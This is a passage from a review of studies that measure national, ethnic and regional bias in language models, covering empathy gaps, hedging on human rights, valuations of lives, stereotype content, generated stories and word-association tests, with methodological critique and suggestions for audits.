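Yu Hou, Hal Daumé III and Rachel Rudinger tested language models for a related bias on a very large scale in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*. Psychologists have found that people perceive weaker emotions in outgroup members than in members of their own group. The researchers gave each model a persona, the perceiver, with a line such as "You are a person from China." The model then read a short account of a real event, such as a series of job rejections. The prompt attributed the account to an experiencer, such as "a person from the United States", and named the emotion. The model rated how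 intense the emotion was from 0 to 100.

The study used 6,050 accounts and paired 21 nationalities in every combination of perceiver and experiencer. For each of the 441 pairs, Hou and colleagues averaged the ratings over all accounts. The empathy gap is the average for the 21 pairs that share a nationality minus the average for the 420 that don't, in standard deviations of the pair averages.

| Model | Average rating | Gap in standard deviations | One standard deviation in points | Approximate gap in points |
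|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 | 2.40 | 12.3 | 20 to 30 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 75.5 | 1.09 | 1.4 | under 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 0.72 | 0.8 | under 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 0.33 | 1.0 | under 1 |

The last column is a rough conversion, because the published standard deviations also include an unspecified "person", which the gap excludes. All four gaps are larger than random reshuffling of the nationalities would produce, but only one, from a small 2024 model, is large in practical terms. The larger Llama model has the smallest gap.

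The wording of the persona also changed the results. When the prompt called for "strict accordance" with the assigned identity, the gap in Llama-3.1-8B rose to 3.78 standard deviations, and its average rating fell from 44 to 21. The same wording left Llama-3.1-70B with no gap. Retelling the accounts in the third person turned Mistral's gap slightly negative. At least in the small Llama model, the measure seems to depend on how strongly the prompt pushes the model to play a part.

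Another possible explanation is that a model may respond to repeated wording rather than its meaning, since a same-nationality prompt uses a phrase such as "a person from China" twice. The study's tests of race are evidence against this, because they used several names for each group and Llama-3.1-8B still gave higher ratings when, for example, a Black perceiver judged an African American experiencer. The nationality tests used only one phrasing, so they can't rule it out. An auditor could check this by pairing "a Chinese citizen" with "someone from China".

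Among individual pairs, Llama-3.1-8B gave its lowest average, about 11 points out of 100, for a Palestinian perceiver judging an Israeli experiencer. Hou and colleagues describe a similar pattern for a Ukrainian judging a Russian and suggest that the model reflects the history of these conflicts. They don't single out Americans and Chinese people, but their released data includes both nationalities.

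The gap does not measure infrahumanization, because it averages over all the emotions. The accounts include guilt, shame and pride as well as fear and anger, so an auditor could separate uniquely human emotions from those shared with other animals. That analysis would still be subject to the old confound, since the accounts contain no arrogance or contempt. For an assistant with no assigned role, the relevant comparison is between an unspecified perceiver's ratings for Chinese and American experiencers.

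### Hedging about human rights

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, tested seven models without personas. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 23 questions, such as whether people from a given country should have the right to a fair and public hearing. Asking these questions about 205 national and stateless identities gave 4,738 prompts per model. The Declaration grants these rights to everyone, so the equal-treatment standard applies without the usual dispute over each country's record.

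An answer counted as hedging if it brought up an opposing view without strongly refuting it, and as non-affirmation if it didn't amount to a yes. Two other language models judged each answer, and a label counted only if both agreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of identities and GPT-4.1 for 10.7%. The other four proprietary models did so for less than 4%.

Javed and colleagues report that hedging depended significantly on identity in four of the seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The evidence is overwhelming only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hedged on 6 of the 23 questions for people from Cuba and Singapore, 5 for Palestinians and Sahrawis, and 3 for people from China.

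Claude Opus 4.1 hedged nine times in all, twice for Israel and once each for seven other identities, so its result depends on a single repeat. If nine hedges fell at random across about 205 identities, at least one identity would get more than one hedge about 16% of the time. The published p-value of 0.036 is much lower because the chi-square test is unreliable when the expected number of hedges per identity is only 0.04.

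A similar problem affects the claim that identity matters more than a country's level of conflict or whether a people is stateless. The comparison uses Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, which was above 0.2 for identity and mostly below 0.1 for the other factors. But with about 205 identity categories and 4,738 answers, chance alone gives a V of about √(204/4,738) = 0.21. Only values well above that, such as 0.31 for hedging by Gemini 2.5 Pro, are evidence of an association.

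Results from reworded questions add some support. When the prompt began "Given their history", hedging depended significantly on identity in all seven models. This dependence was less common when the prompt asked whether a group should be *denied* a right.

Responses also varied by right. No model hedged on slavery or torture, but models hedged most on the right to take part in elections and most often failed to affirm the right to return to one's country. Those two rights are the subject of current political disputes, and a model that describes such a dispute isn't necessarily treating anyone as less than human. Still, in one answer, a model weighed a group's right to return against national security, which makes a universal right conditional for that group. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Claude models each failed to affirm one right for people from the United States, so the results don't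 show a simple preference for Americans.

Javed and colleagues also tried to reduce the behavior by steering, or adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations as it runs. They could do this only with Mistral-7B, because the companies behind the other six models don't release their weights. Pushing the activations away from the direction for the group's identity reduced hedging and non-affirmation overall, and the model could still name the capitals of the 20 countries it had treated worst. When they removed the direction completely, the model's answers got worse and it failed to name capitals.

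This is a promising result for one small model, but it may not carry over to rival nations. Mistral most often failed to affirm rights for people from places such as the Marshall Islands, Comoros and Iceland, which looks more like unfamiliarity than hostility. A method that corrects for unfamiliarity may do nothing to reduce hostility.

### Exchange rates between lives

A model can affirm every right for every group and still rank their lives, because the rights questions never make it choose. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They treated each choice as a noisy comparison of two utilities, numbers that represent how much the model values an outcome. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average utilities μ and spreads σ, the probability of choosing *x* is

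P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer finds the utilities that best reproduce all the choices. For lives, each outcome combines a nationality with a number of people, *N*, and the researchers fitted a curve to each nationality:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The exchange rate is the ratio of the two numbers at which the curves for two nationalities give equal utility. If nationalities A and B have the same slope *a*, then

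*N*_A / *N*_B = exp((*b*_B − *b*_A) / *a*)

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave one Japanese life as much weight as about ten American lives. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. This is the opposite of what one would expect if an American company's model treated Americans as its ingroup.

The exchange rate is easy to misread because it depends on the slope in the formula as well as on the preference between nationalities. Suppose a model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 69% of the time, which is a utility difference of 0.5 if the combined spread is 1. With a slope of 0.5, the exchange rate is exp(0.5/0.5), or 2.7 American lives to one Japanese life. With a slope of 0.2, it is exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12. The preference between nationalities is the same in both cases, but the number of lives affects the model's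 choices less when the slope is lower. With a slope of 0.2, the model would save ten Americans over one American only 68% of the time, compared with 88% for a slope of 0.5. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a modest national preference in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives.

Forced choice is the other weak point. A model that treats all lives as equal can't show this when it must pick A or B, so any slight habit, such as a tendency to pick one country's name, decides the result. Averaging over both orders removes a bias toward the first option but not toward a name. Choices might also reflect assumptions about need, since a model may infer that people in Pakistan have less access to medical care. That could be a defensible reason to help them first, but it can't easily explain a tenfold difference between Japan and the United States.

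GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026, so its exchange rates are poor evidence about those of current models. A retest should offer "no preference" as a third option and report how often each model takes it. It should also report the raw choice rates when both options save the same number of people, and how reliably each model prefers saving ten people to saving one of the same nationality.

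## Stereotypes of nations in trait ratings and generated stories

A language model's choices between lives can show which nationality it favors, but not how it stereotypes each one. Two countries might rank equally low because one seems dangerous and the other useless. Psychologists distinguish such cases with the stereotype content model, a theory that describes stereotypes by warmth (how well-meaning a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems).

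### The stereotype content model

*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) starts from the idea that people want to know whether an unfamiliar group intends to harm them and whether it is able to. In the first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups in American society on four scales, each running from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

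| Scale | Items |
|---|---|
| Competence | competent, confident, independent, competitive, intelligent |
| Warmth | tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere |
| Status | how prestigious the group's jobs are, how economically successful it is, how well educated it is |
| Competition | whether special breaks, power or resources for the group come at the expense of "people like me" |

The theory links a different emotion to each of the four combinations of high and low warmth and competence. The examples, from Fiske and colleagues, describe stereotypes in the United States around 2000.

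| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Pity (elderly people, disabled people) | Admiration (the ingroup, close allies) |
| **Low warmth** | Contempt (welfare recipients, poor people) | Envy (Asians, Jews, rich people) |

Fiske and colleagues argue that the flattering part of a stereotype often supports the unflattering part. If people think an outgroup is clever but cold, they explain its success by its cleverness and use its coldness to justify excluding it. Earlier researchers had mostly treated prejudice as simple dislike, so they took a flattering stereotype as a sign of tolerance.

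The theory also predicts that high-status groups will seem competent, because people tend to assume that success is earned. Groups that compete with the person judging them should seem cold, because their goals conflict with that person's own.

*Stereotype content model across cultures* (Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues, 2009) later tested the theory on nations. In the study, 755 people in seven European Union countries rated the competence and warmth of the 15 nations that then belonged to the EU. Germany and the United Kingdom averaged 4.01 on competence and 2.73 on warmth. Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain averaged 3.13 on competence and 3.53 on warmth, and the other eight fell in between. Thirteen of the 15 nations had significantly different scores on the two scales, so a single score would misdescribe nearly all of them.

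Status predicted competence strongly (r = 0.89). Competition predicted coldness only weakly (r = −0.25), and the French, Dutch and British samples showed no detectable link between the two, possibly because EU members are partners whose interests rarely clash badly. The link between competition and coldness is the one that matters for rival states, but evidence about allies can't settle whether it holds for them.

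Cuddy and colleagues also found that when people in Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea rated groups in their own societies, they did not place their own groups among those high on both scales, whereas Americans and Europeans did. They still derogated some outgroups. A model given a Chinese persona might likewise rate Chinese people modestly and Americans worse, and an auditor who checked only for high ingroup ratings would miss the bias.

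### The enemy image

Image theory comes from international relations research and deals directly with rival states. In this theory, people's stereotype of a country depends on how they see their relationship with it: whether its goals are compatible with theirs, how powerful it is, and how they rank its culture. The enemy image is the stereotype of a rival nation as hostile, capable and untrustworthy.

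| Image | Goals | Power | Cultural status | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | Compatible | Similar | Similar | Well-meaning and capable |
| Enemy | Incompatible | Similar | Similar | Hostile, capable, untrustworthy |
| Dependent | Open to exploitation | Weaker | Lower | Incapable, in need of guidance |
| Barbarian | Incompatible | Stronger | Lower | Violent and uncivilized |

Alexander, Brewer and Herrmann (1999) tested these four images in three experiments. The researchers described different relationships with another group and had participants imagine themselves in them. In the first two experiments, the description alone produced the predicted images, and some images were more likely when participants were highly aroused. In the third, an indirect test showed that the images also come to mind spontaneously. *Images in International Relations* uses a slightly different list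 (enemy, ally, colony and degenerate) and examines whether an image also affects how people interpret new information and which foreign policies they choose.

The two theories overlap. In image theory, an enemy is competent and cold, like the envied groups in the stereotype content model, and a dependent is incompetent but fairly harmless, like the pitied groups. But image theory separates power from cultural status, while the stereotype content model combines them. A state with a large army and a supposedly backward culture fits the barbarian image, and its average competence score would hide that contrast. An auditor who uses the warmth and competence items on countries should therefore add separate questions about power and culture.

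A single favorability score loses even more. Suppose a model's overall favorability toward a country depends three times as much on warmth as on competence:

favorability = 0.75 × warmth + 0.25 × competence

If a model rates country A at 1.5 on warmth and 4.5 on competence, A's favorability is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 4.5 = 2.25. If it rates country B at 2.25 on both, B gets the same score, even though the model has an enemy image of A and a contemptuous image of B. Other weights only change which pairs of countries get the same score. The difference between the images could matter in a crisis briefing, where a model with an enemy image of a country might overstate the country's hostile plans and a model with a contemptuous image might understate what the country can do.

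The experiments with imagined relationships also suggest a test for models. An auditor could describe a fictional country whose goals, power and culture compare with those of the United States as China's do, then ask the model to rate the warmth and competence of the fictional country and China. If the model rates the fictional country 2.5 on warmth and China 1.8, the relationship can account for the 2.5, but the 0.7-point difference has to come from something else the model associates with China.

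### Trait ratings from language models

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) used traits generated by the models. They prompted ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would use to describe a group. The prompts covered 87 social categories, using 1,366 terms.

Warmth and competence accounted for only about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral, and 63% of those from Llama 3. A fuller set of 14 dimensions covered 88% to 94%. This set splits warmth into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness. The other ten dimensions are status, beliefs, appearance, emotion, occupation, health, deviance, geography, family and membership of other social groups.

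Measuring sociability and morality separately is useful for rival nations, because someone can think of a people as hospitable but dishonest, and an average of the two would look neutral. High assertiveness can mean confidence or aggression. Beliefs matter too, because a model might associate Chinese people with communism without rating them as cold or incompetent.

Nicolas and Caliskan also distinguish how a group scores on a dimension from how often that dimension comes up in descriptions of the group. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but when describing them freely, they talk mostly about the warmth of nurses and the competence of doctors. Similarly, a model could give Americans and Chinese people equal ratings for honesty but mention honesty only when describing Chinese people.

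On a scale from −1 to +1, the listed traits had an average pleasantness of +0.19 for ChatGPT, +0.26 for Mixtral, and −0.03 for Llama 3, which was indistinguishable from zero. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that safeguards added in post-training made ChatGPT and Mixtral more positive. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

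A larger problem for an auditor is that the prompt asks what most Americans think, so a harsh answer, like one given under an American persona, may just be an accurate prediction of their views. Fiske and colleagues similarly said they were not interested in respondents' personal beliefs, to make unflattering stereotypes easier to report. A later version of the study, *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025), found very similar sets of dimensions when it asked about personal and cultural stereotypes. The ratings may still have differed in how negative they were, so an audit of national bias should ask both questions and compare the answers.

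Very little of this work concerns nations. Only four of the 87 categories are nationalities: American, Mexican, Indian and German. None is a major rival of the United States, and broader labels such as "Asian" and "Middle Eastern" cover both allies and rivals.

### Chinese regions and the link to decisions

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) examined decisions as well as ratings in much newer models. It tested three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2) and three American ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The groups were residents of 34 regions, the provincial-level divisions on China's official list, so the results concern regional bias within one country, not between nations.

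The prompt asked the model to rate its "default impression" of a region's residents on one trait at a time, from 1 to 5. Four traits measured warmth (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four measured competence (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition). For every model and trait, the highest-rated region scored at least one point above the lowest, and the largest gap was three points out of a possible four.

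In all six models, regions with higher warmth ratings tended to have lower competence ratings. The correlations ranged from −0.56 for Gemini to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and all but GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. This resembles the mixed stereotypes that Fiske and colleagues describe. Competence ratings also correlated strongly between models, at 0.80 or higher for every pair, including pairs of a Chinese and an American model.

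In the decision tasks, each model chose between two candidates who differed only in region. The nine tasks covered education, work and social life, and included selecting someone for a job and deciding whom to trust. Di and colleagues used every pair of regions in both orders, which gave 10,098 choices per model. A region's score on a task is the share of its comparisons that its candidate won.

In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every one. In this design, such extreme scores reflect the consistency of a model's preferences more than their strength. If a model ranks the 34 regions in a strict order and always picks the higher one, the scores are 0, 1/33, 2/33 and so on up to 1, and their standard deviation is 0.30. This is the largest possible value, and random choices would produce about 0.06. Qwen and Claude both reached 0.30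 on all three education tasks.

A model that uses region only to break ties would get the same 0.30 as one that rejects a better candidate from a disfavored region. To distinguish them, an auditor could improve the disfavored candidate's grades step by step and record how large an advantage it takes to change the model's choice.

Ratings and decisions both followed regional wealth. Averaged over the six models, the correlation with a region's gross domestic product was 0.81 for competence, −0.33 for warmth and 0.76 for work decisions. The paper's main analysis gives no direct correlation between ratings and decisions, but its figures limit what that correlation can be. If two rankings have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with a third, the correlation between the two must lie in the range

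*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlations with average income were −0.33 for warmth ratings, 0.80 for competence ratings and 0.80 for social decisions (whom to trust, cooperate with or date). These figures imply that social decisions have a correlation of at most about 0.30 with warmth ratings and at least 0.28 with competence ratings. An auditor should therefore not assume that a model which rates Chinese people as warm will also trust a Chinese candidate.

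### From early story tests to assigned roles

Stories measure stereotypes less directly than trait ratings, because the model gives characters jobs, homes and problems without openly judging anyone. Nicolas and Caliskan's 2025 paper supports using both methods, because the traits models listed for a group predicted the stories they wrote about it.

The early results concerned wealth and visibility more than rivalry. Venkit and colleagues reported in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (2023) that GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, wrote more negative stories about nationalities whose countries had fewer internet users. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2025), Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi found that newer models conveyed hardship and sadness more often in stories set in poorer countries. Such stories may be partly accurate, since poverty causes hardship, but they become a stereotype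 when hardship is nearly all that a model writes about a country.

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, looked at the roles that characters of each nationality play. They began with 500,000 existing stories of up to 100 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2, all old models by late 2026. Half of the prompts had no difference in power between characters, as in one about two American partners on a date. The other half put one character in a stronger position, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need".

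Searching for country names wrongly marked some characters as foreign, because a story may mention Mexican food or Michael Jordan. In a hand-labeled sample, only 59% of the weaker characters that the search marked as foreign were foreign. A language model trained for the task raised this share to 98%.

In the stories with unequal roles, the stronger character was foreign 145 times and the weaker one 8,919 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Most of that ratio is probably due to the prompts. They specified an American doctor but left the patient's nationality open, so a foreign doctor could appear only as someone with two identities, such as an Italian American. A fair comparison would leave both nationalities open and count how often each nationality gets each role.

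Nguyen and colleagues also compare the foreign-born share of the US population, 14.3%, with 1.8% for characters in the stories without a power difference. The two percentages measure different things, because the 1.8% is the share of those stories that mention a foreign country at all, and very short stories rarely say where anyone was born.

The distribution of foreign nationalities among roles is more informative because the prompts did not fix it. For each country with more than 15 characters, the researchers calculated how often its characters appeared in each of 150 possible roles, then grouped countries with similar patterns.

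| Countries | Most common role | Share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee of an American software developer | 59.3% | 2.75 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of an American doctor | 57.5% | 2.90 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of an American nurse | 50.5% | 2.97 |
| Fourteen countries, including France, Japan, Canada and Brazil | Friend learning a skill from an American | 19.5% | 4.27 |
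| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Struggling student in a language class | 17.7% | 4.66 |

Entropy measures how varied the characters' roles are, from 0 if every character has the same role to 7.23 if all 150 roles are equally common. An entropy of 2.75 corresponds to about seven equally common roles (2^2.75), and 4.66 to about 25. The group that includes China had the most varied roles, although in one story an American man orders his Chinese wife to do the chores because "men don't do chores".

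None of these roles resembles the enemy image. Russia and Ukraine fall in the same group even though they are at war, and their characters are mostly junior programmers. A patient or trainee whom an American rescues or instructs is much closer to the dependent image. But stories about school, work and romance are unlikely to include an enemy, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the models did not associate Russia or China with the enemy image.

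To check whether the models were simply favoring whichever country the prompt named, Nguyen and colleagues generated 292,500 more stories with GPT-4.1 Nano, with the stronger character coming from each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 stories contained a character from another country, always in the weaker role. Prompts that named the United States produced 21 of these, and prompts that named the Netherlands, the next highest, produced 6. The average for all countries except the United States was about 0.8. At least in this model, a foreigner in need of help appears far more often with an American than with a character from any other country.

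The researchers also argue that a change of model does not explain why the second set had so few foreign characters, since the rate was 1.4% in the new stories about Americans and 1.8% in the old ones. However, the 1.8% is a share of all 500,000 old stories, and half of those came from prompts without a stronger or weaker character. Among the comparable half, the old rate is 8,919/250,000, or 3.6%. GPT-4.1 Nano therefore wrote foreign characters less than half as often as the older models, and part of the drop may well be due to the model.

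In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) had five models invent profiles of Palestinians and Israelis under 640 conditions, which varied the person's role and whether the setting was a war. In war settings, the Palestinians were often poor and in roles concerned with survival, while the Israelis mostly remained middle-class and kept specialized professions.

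These profiles fail the equal-treatment standard. Whether they fail the record standard is less clear, because the war has affected incomes and daily life very differently on the two sides. An auditor would need employment and income data for both populations to tell how much the models exaggerate the difference. The profiles are also sympathetic, and an auditor relying on a favorability score could mistake that for good treatment, even though pity goes with low perceived competence.

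### StereoTales

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of generated stories, covers many kinds of groups. In it, 23 recent models wrote more than 650,000 stories of about 200 words each in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and placed the character in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model invented everything else. Three other language models then read each story and recorded 19 attributes of the character, including gender, education, region of origin and immigration status.

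The researchers looked for traits that appeared unusually often with the attribute in the prompt. Their measure is called lift:

lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* | *a*) / P(*b*)

If, for example, 4% of all characters work in finance but 10% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 10/4 = 2.5. An association counted if its lift was at least 2 and it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This threshold makes associations with common traits hard to detect. If 60% of all characters have a degree, the lift for a degree can't exceed 100/60 = 1.67, even for a group in which every character has one.

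This procedure found 1,580 different associations. In the United Kingdom, 247 people each rated 50 of them, scoring each association on a five-point scale for whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association, and it counted as harmful if the median rating was at least 4.

Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and these made up 15% of all associations. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and ten linked high income with being Jewish. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations even though it answers 99.7% of questions correctly on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias, so a nearly perfect score on such a test does not rule out stereotyped stories.

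The harmful associations also varied with the language of the prompt. About half of those a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models disproportionately portrayed Latin American immigrants as uneducated. Harmful associations tended to shift toward groups that are minorities where the language is spoken. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models adopt the stereotypes of the culture that a language evokes.

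That is probably part of the explanation, but chance may make the stereotypes look more specific to particular languages than they are. Each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language. With so few, a moderate association will pass a strict significance test in some languages and fail it in others, even if the model's underlying tendency is the same in all ten.

The 23 models also rated the associations, using the same questions as the human raters. Their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. Models rated stereotypes about immigration status, religion, education and income as less harmful than people did, and gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful. They also tended to rate stereotypes about geographic origin as more harmful, but this difference was not statistically significant.

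Giskard (2026), the company that led the study, says in its summary that models generate content they would themselves flag as harmful. This kind of gap between direct answers and other outputs defines hidden bias, but it does not require a model to conceal anything. One story about a Jewish banker is unremarkable, and the stereotype appears only in the proportions across hundreds of stories. A model that writes one story at a time has no access to those proportions, so asking it to check its own story for stereotypes is unlikely to help much.

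Le Jeune and colleagues found fewer harmful associations when they prompted models to avoid stereotypical depictions. When they asked for diverse and inclusive characters, the number was about the same as with no instruction.

The main limitation of StereoTales for measuring national bias is that it records origin by broad region, such as South Asia or Europe, and reports no findings for individual nations. The raters were also all in the United Kingdom, and about 90% were white, so they may not have recognized stereotypes that are familiar only in, say, India or China.

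An auditor could easily adapt the method by replacing the attributes with nationalities and adding situations in which an enemy image could appear, such as a trade negotiation, a border incident or a theft of company secrets. The prompt should not specify who is honest or who is at fault. Stories in which characters from China are both more skilled and more deceitful than those from the United States and Brazil would fit the pattern of an enemy image, while stories in which they are deceitful and inept would be closer to contempt.

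## Word associations, unfinished sentences and assigned nationalities

A word association test is quicker than comparing hundreds of generated stories. It is indirect because an attitude is inferred from associations or choices without asking about it.

### The Implicit Association Test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the best-known test of this kind, the Implicit Association Test, in 1998. In a version about nations, words might appear on a screen one at a time, and the person would sort each with one of two keys as fast as possible. Some words are names of American or Chinese cities, and the others are pleasant or unpleasant words such as "joy" and "agony". In one part of the test, American cities share a key with pleasant words and Chinese cities share the other with unpleasant ones. In another part, the pairing is reversed. Someone who sorts faster when "Denver" and "joy" share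 a key is assumed to associate the United States more strongly with pleasant things, relative to China.

The usual score is a difference in average reaction time divided by the standard deviation of that person's times:

*D* = (mean time with the reversed pairing − mean time with the original pairing) / standard deviation

If the averages are 850 and 700 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 300, *D* is 150/300 = 0.5. The score runs from −2 to 2. It is relative, so it can't distinguish liking Americans from disliking Chinese people.

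*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) gave the test to 83 Dutch people. Straattaal is a street slang that mixes Dutch with words from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages. Participants sorted slang words, their standard Dutch equivalents, and first names such as Mohamed and Martijn. The average score of 0.99 indicated a strong association between the slang and names that suggest a migration background.

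Psychologists disagree about what such a score means. Researchers traditionally saw it as a measure of attitudes that people can't or won't express, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026). A newer view is that it reflects which things a person has often encountered together. On this view, an American who keeps reading about Chinese cyberattacks could associate China with danger without believing anything bad about Chinese people.

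They also disagree about how well the score predicts behavior. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues pooled studies of ethnic and racial discrimination, and in 2015 they described the effects as small and "of unknown societal significance". Defenders of the test reply that small effects add up over many decisions. Both points can be true. For example, a correlation of 0.15 between score and behavior would explain only about 2% of the variation in people's behavior (0.15²), which is far too little to judge one person by but could still matter across a million job applications.

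### Assigning words to nations

A language model's response time depends on its hardware and the length of its answer, so it can't stand in for a person's reaction time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the model's choices instead of its speed in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and asked it to write one label after each word.

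For nations, the labels could be "American" and "Chinese", and the list could contain eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words. Here is an invented result:

| Label chosen | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Chinese | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The published formula adds the share of "American" words that are pleasant to the share of "Chinese" words that are unpleasant, then subtracts 1:

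bias = 7/10 + 5/6 − 1 ≈ 0.53

A score of 1 means the model gave every pleasant word to Americans and every unpleasant word to Chinese people. A score of −1 means it did the opposite, and 0 means no association.

The worked example in the same paper uses a slightly different rule, which divides by the number of words of each type. Apsel and Jones also describe the score this way. Here the rule gives 7/8 + 5/8 − 1 = 0.50. The difference is usually small, but the published formula divides by zero if the model assigns all 16 words to one nation. The worked example's rule gives 0 in that case, so it is safer.

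Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had done well on direct tests, correctly answering that there was not enough information in 98% of the BBQ questions where this was true. But in one word test, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared. One of the two exceptions was the association of Asian names with unpleasant words, although this is weak evidence about China because "Asian" is such a broad category.

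The word scores also predicted decisions. In one task, GPT-4 invented two people and then recommended which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices may have influenced its decisions. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists. A high score for China would be a reason to test decisions about Chinese people, but it could not replace those tests.

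### What the word test measures in newer models

Oldenhof and colleagues gave a similar word test to seven newer models, using 75 slang words, their standard equivalents and pairs of names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 0.80, Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and Qwen3-30B 0.05. Naming the two language varieties and the two groups in the prompt raised the scores by 0.36 on average.

These scores are not necessarily signs of prejudice. Straattaal did develop among migrants and their children, so the association is partly accurate. National associations can also be accurate, as when a model matches "communist" with China, which is governed by a communist party. An auditor interested in hostility should therefore use words such as "cruel" or "honest", which don't state facts about a country.

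The most useful part of the study may be a check in which Oldenhof and colleagues gave 40 other Dutch participants the word test itself, with no time pressure. The average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants assigned every word to the stereotypical name. The researchers suspect that participants noticed two kinds of words and two kinds of names and matched them up. If so, the test is indirect but doesn't measure automatic associations.

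A model could also treat the list as a puzzle with an intended solution. The direction of the match would still be informative, because the model could have assigned the unpleasant words to Americans. The size of the score would be much less informative, because a slight preference could decide how the whole list is split. An auditor could reduce this problem by putting pleasant and unpleasant words in separate prompts, so that neither list has an obvious split. As with rating scales, separate pairings with a third nationality, such as Brazilians, would provide a reference.

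In people, scores on the Implicit Association Test correlated only weakly with direct ratings of the slang (0.19, not statistically significant). In models, word scores correlated more strongly with direct ratings (0.58). The two methods may therefore measure much the same learned associations in a model, so an indirect test doesn't necessarily reveal a separate, hidden attitude.

The result can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Apsel and Jones ran the word test on 15 of the original stereotypes, 50 times each.

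| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Of the two large drops, Claude's is more convincing because it was measured within a single model, whereas OpenAI's was measured between two models that may differ in more than reasoning.

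Reasoning did not weaken all associations. Some neutral words often appear near unpleasant words, as "cause" does, or near pleasant ones, as "restore" does. The models' associations with such words were about as strong with reasoning as without it. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in the values about social groups that a model learned in post-training. It is unclear whether those values cover nationalities as firmly as they do race and gender, so an auditor should run a national version of the test with reasoning on and off.

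### Names as a cue to nationality

A name can hint at a nationality without stating it. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to predict math competition scores and rate authenticity for 45,000 invented people with names from nine ethnic groups. They prompted the models in English, Chinese and Thai, with names in either Latin letters or the script of the prompt, and collected 900,000 responses.

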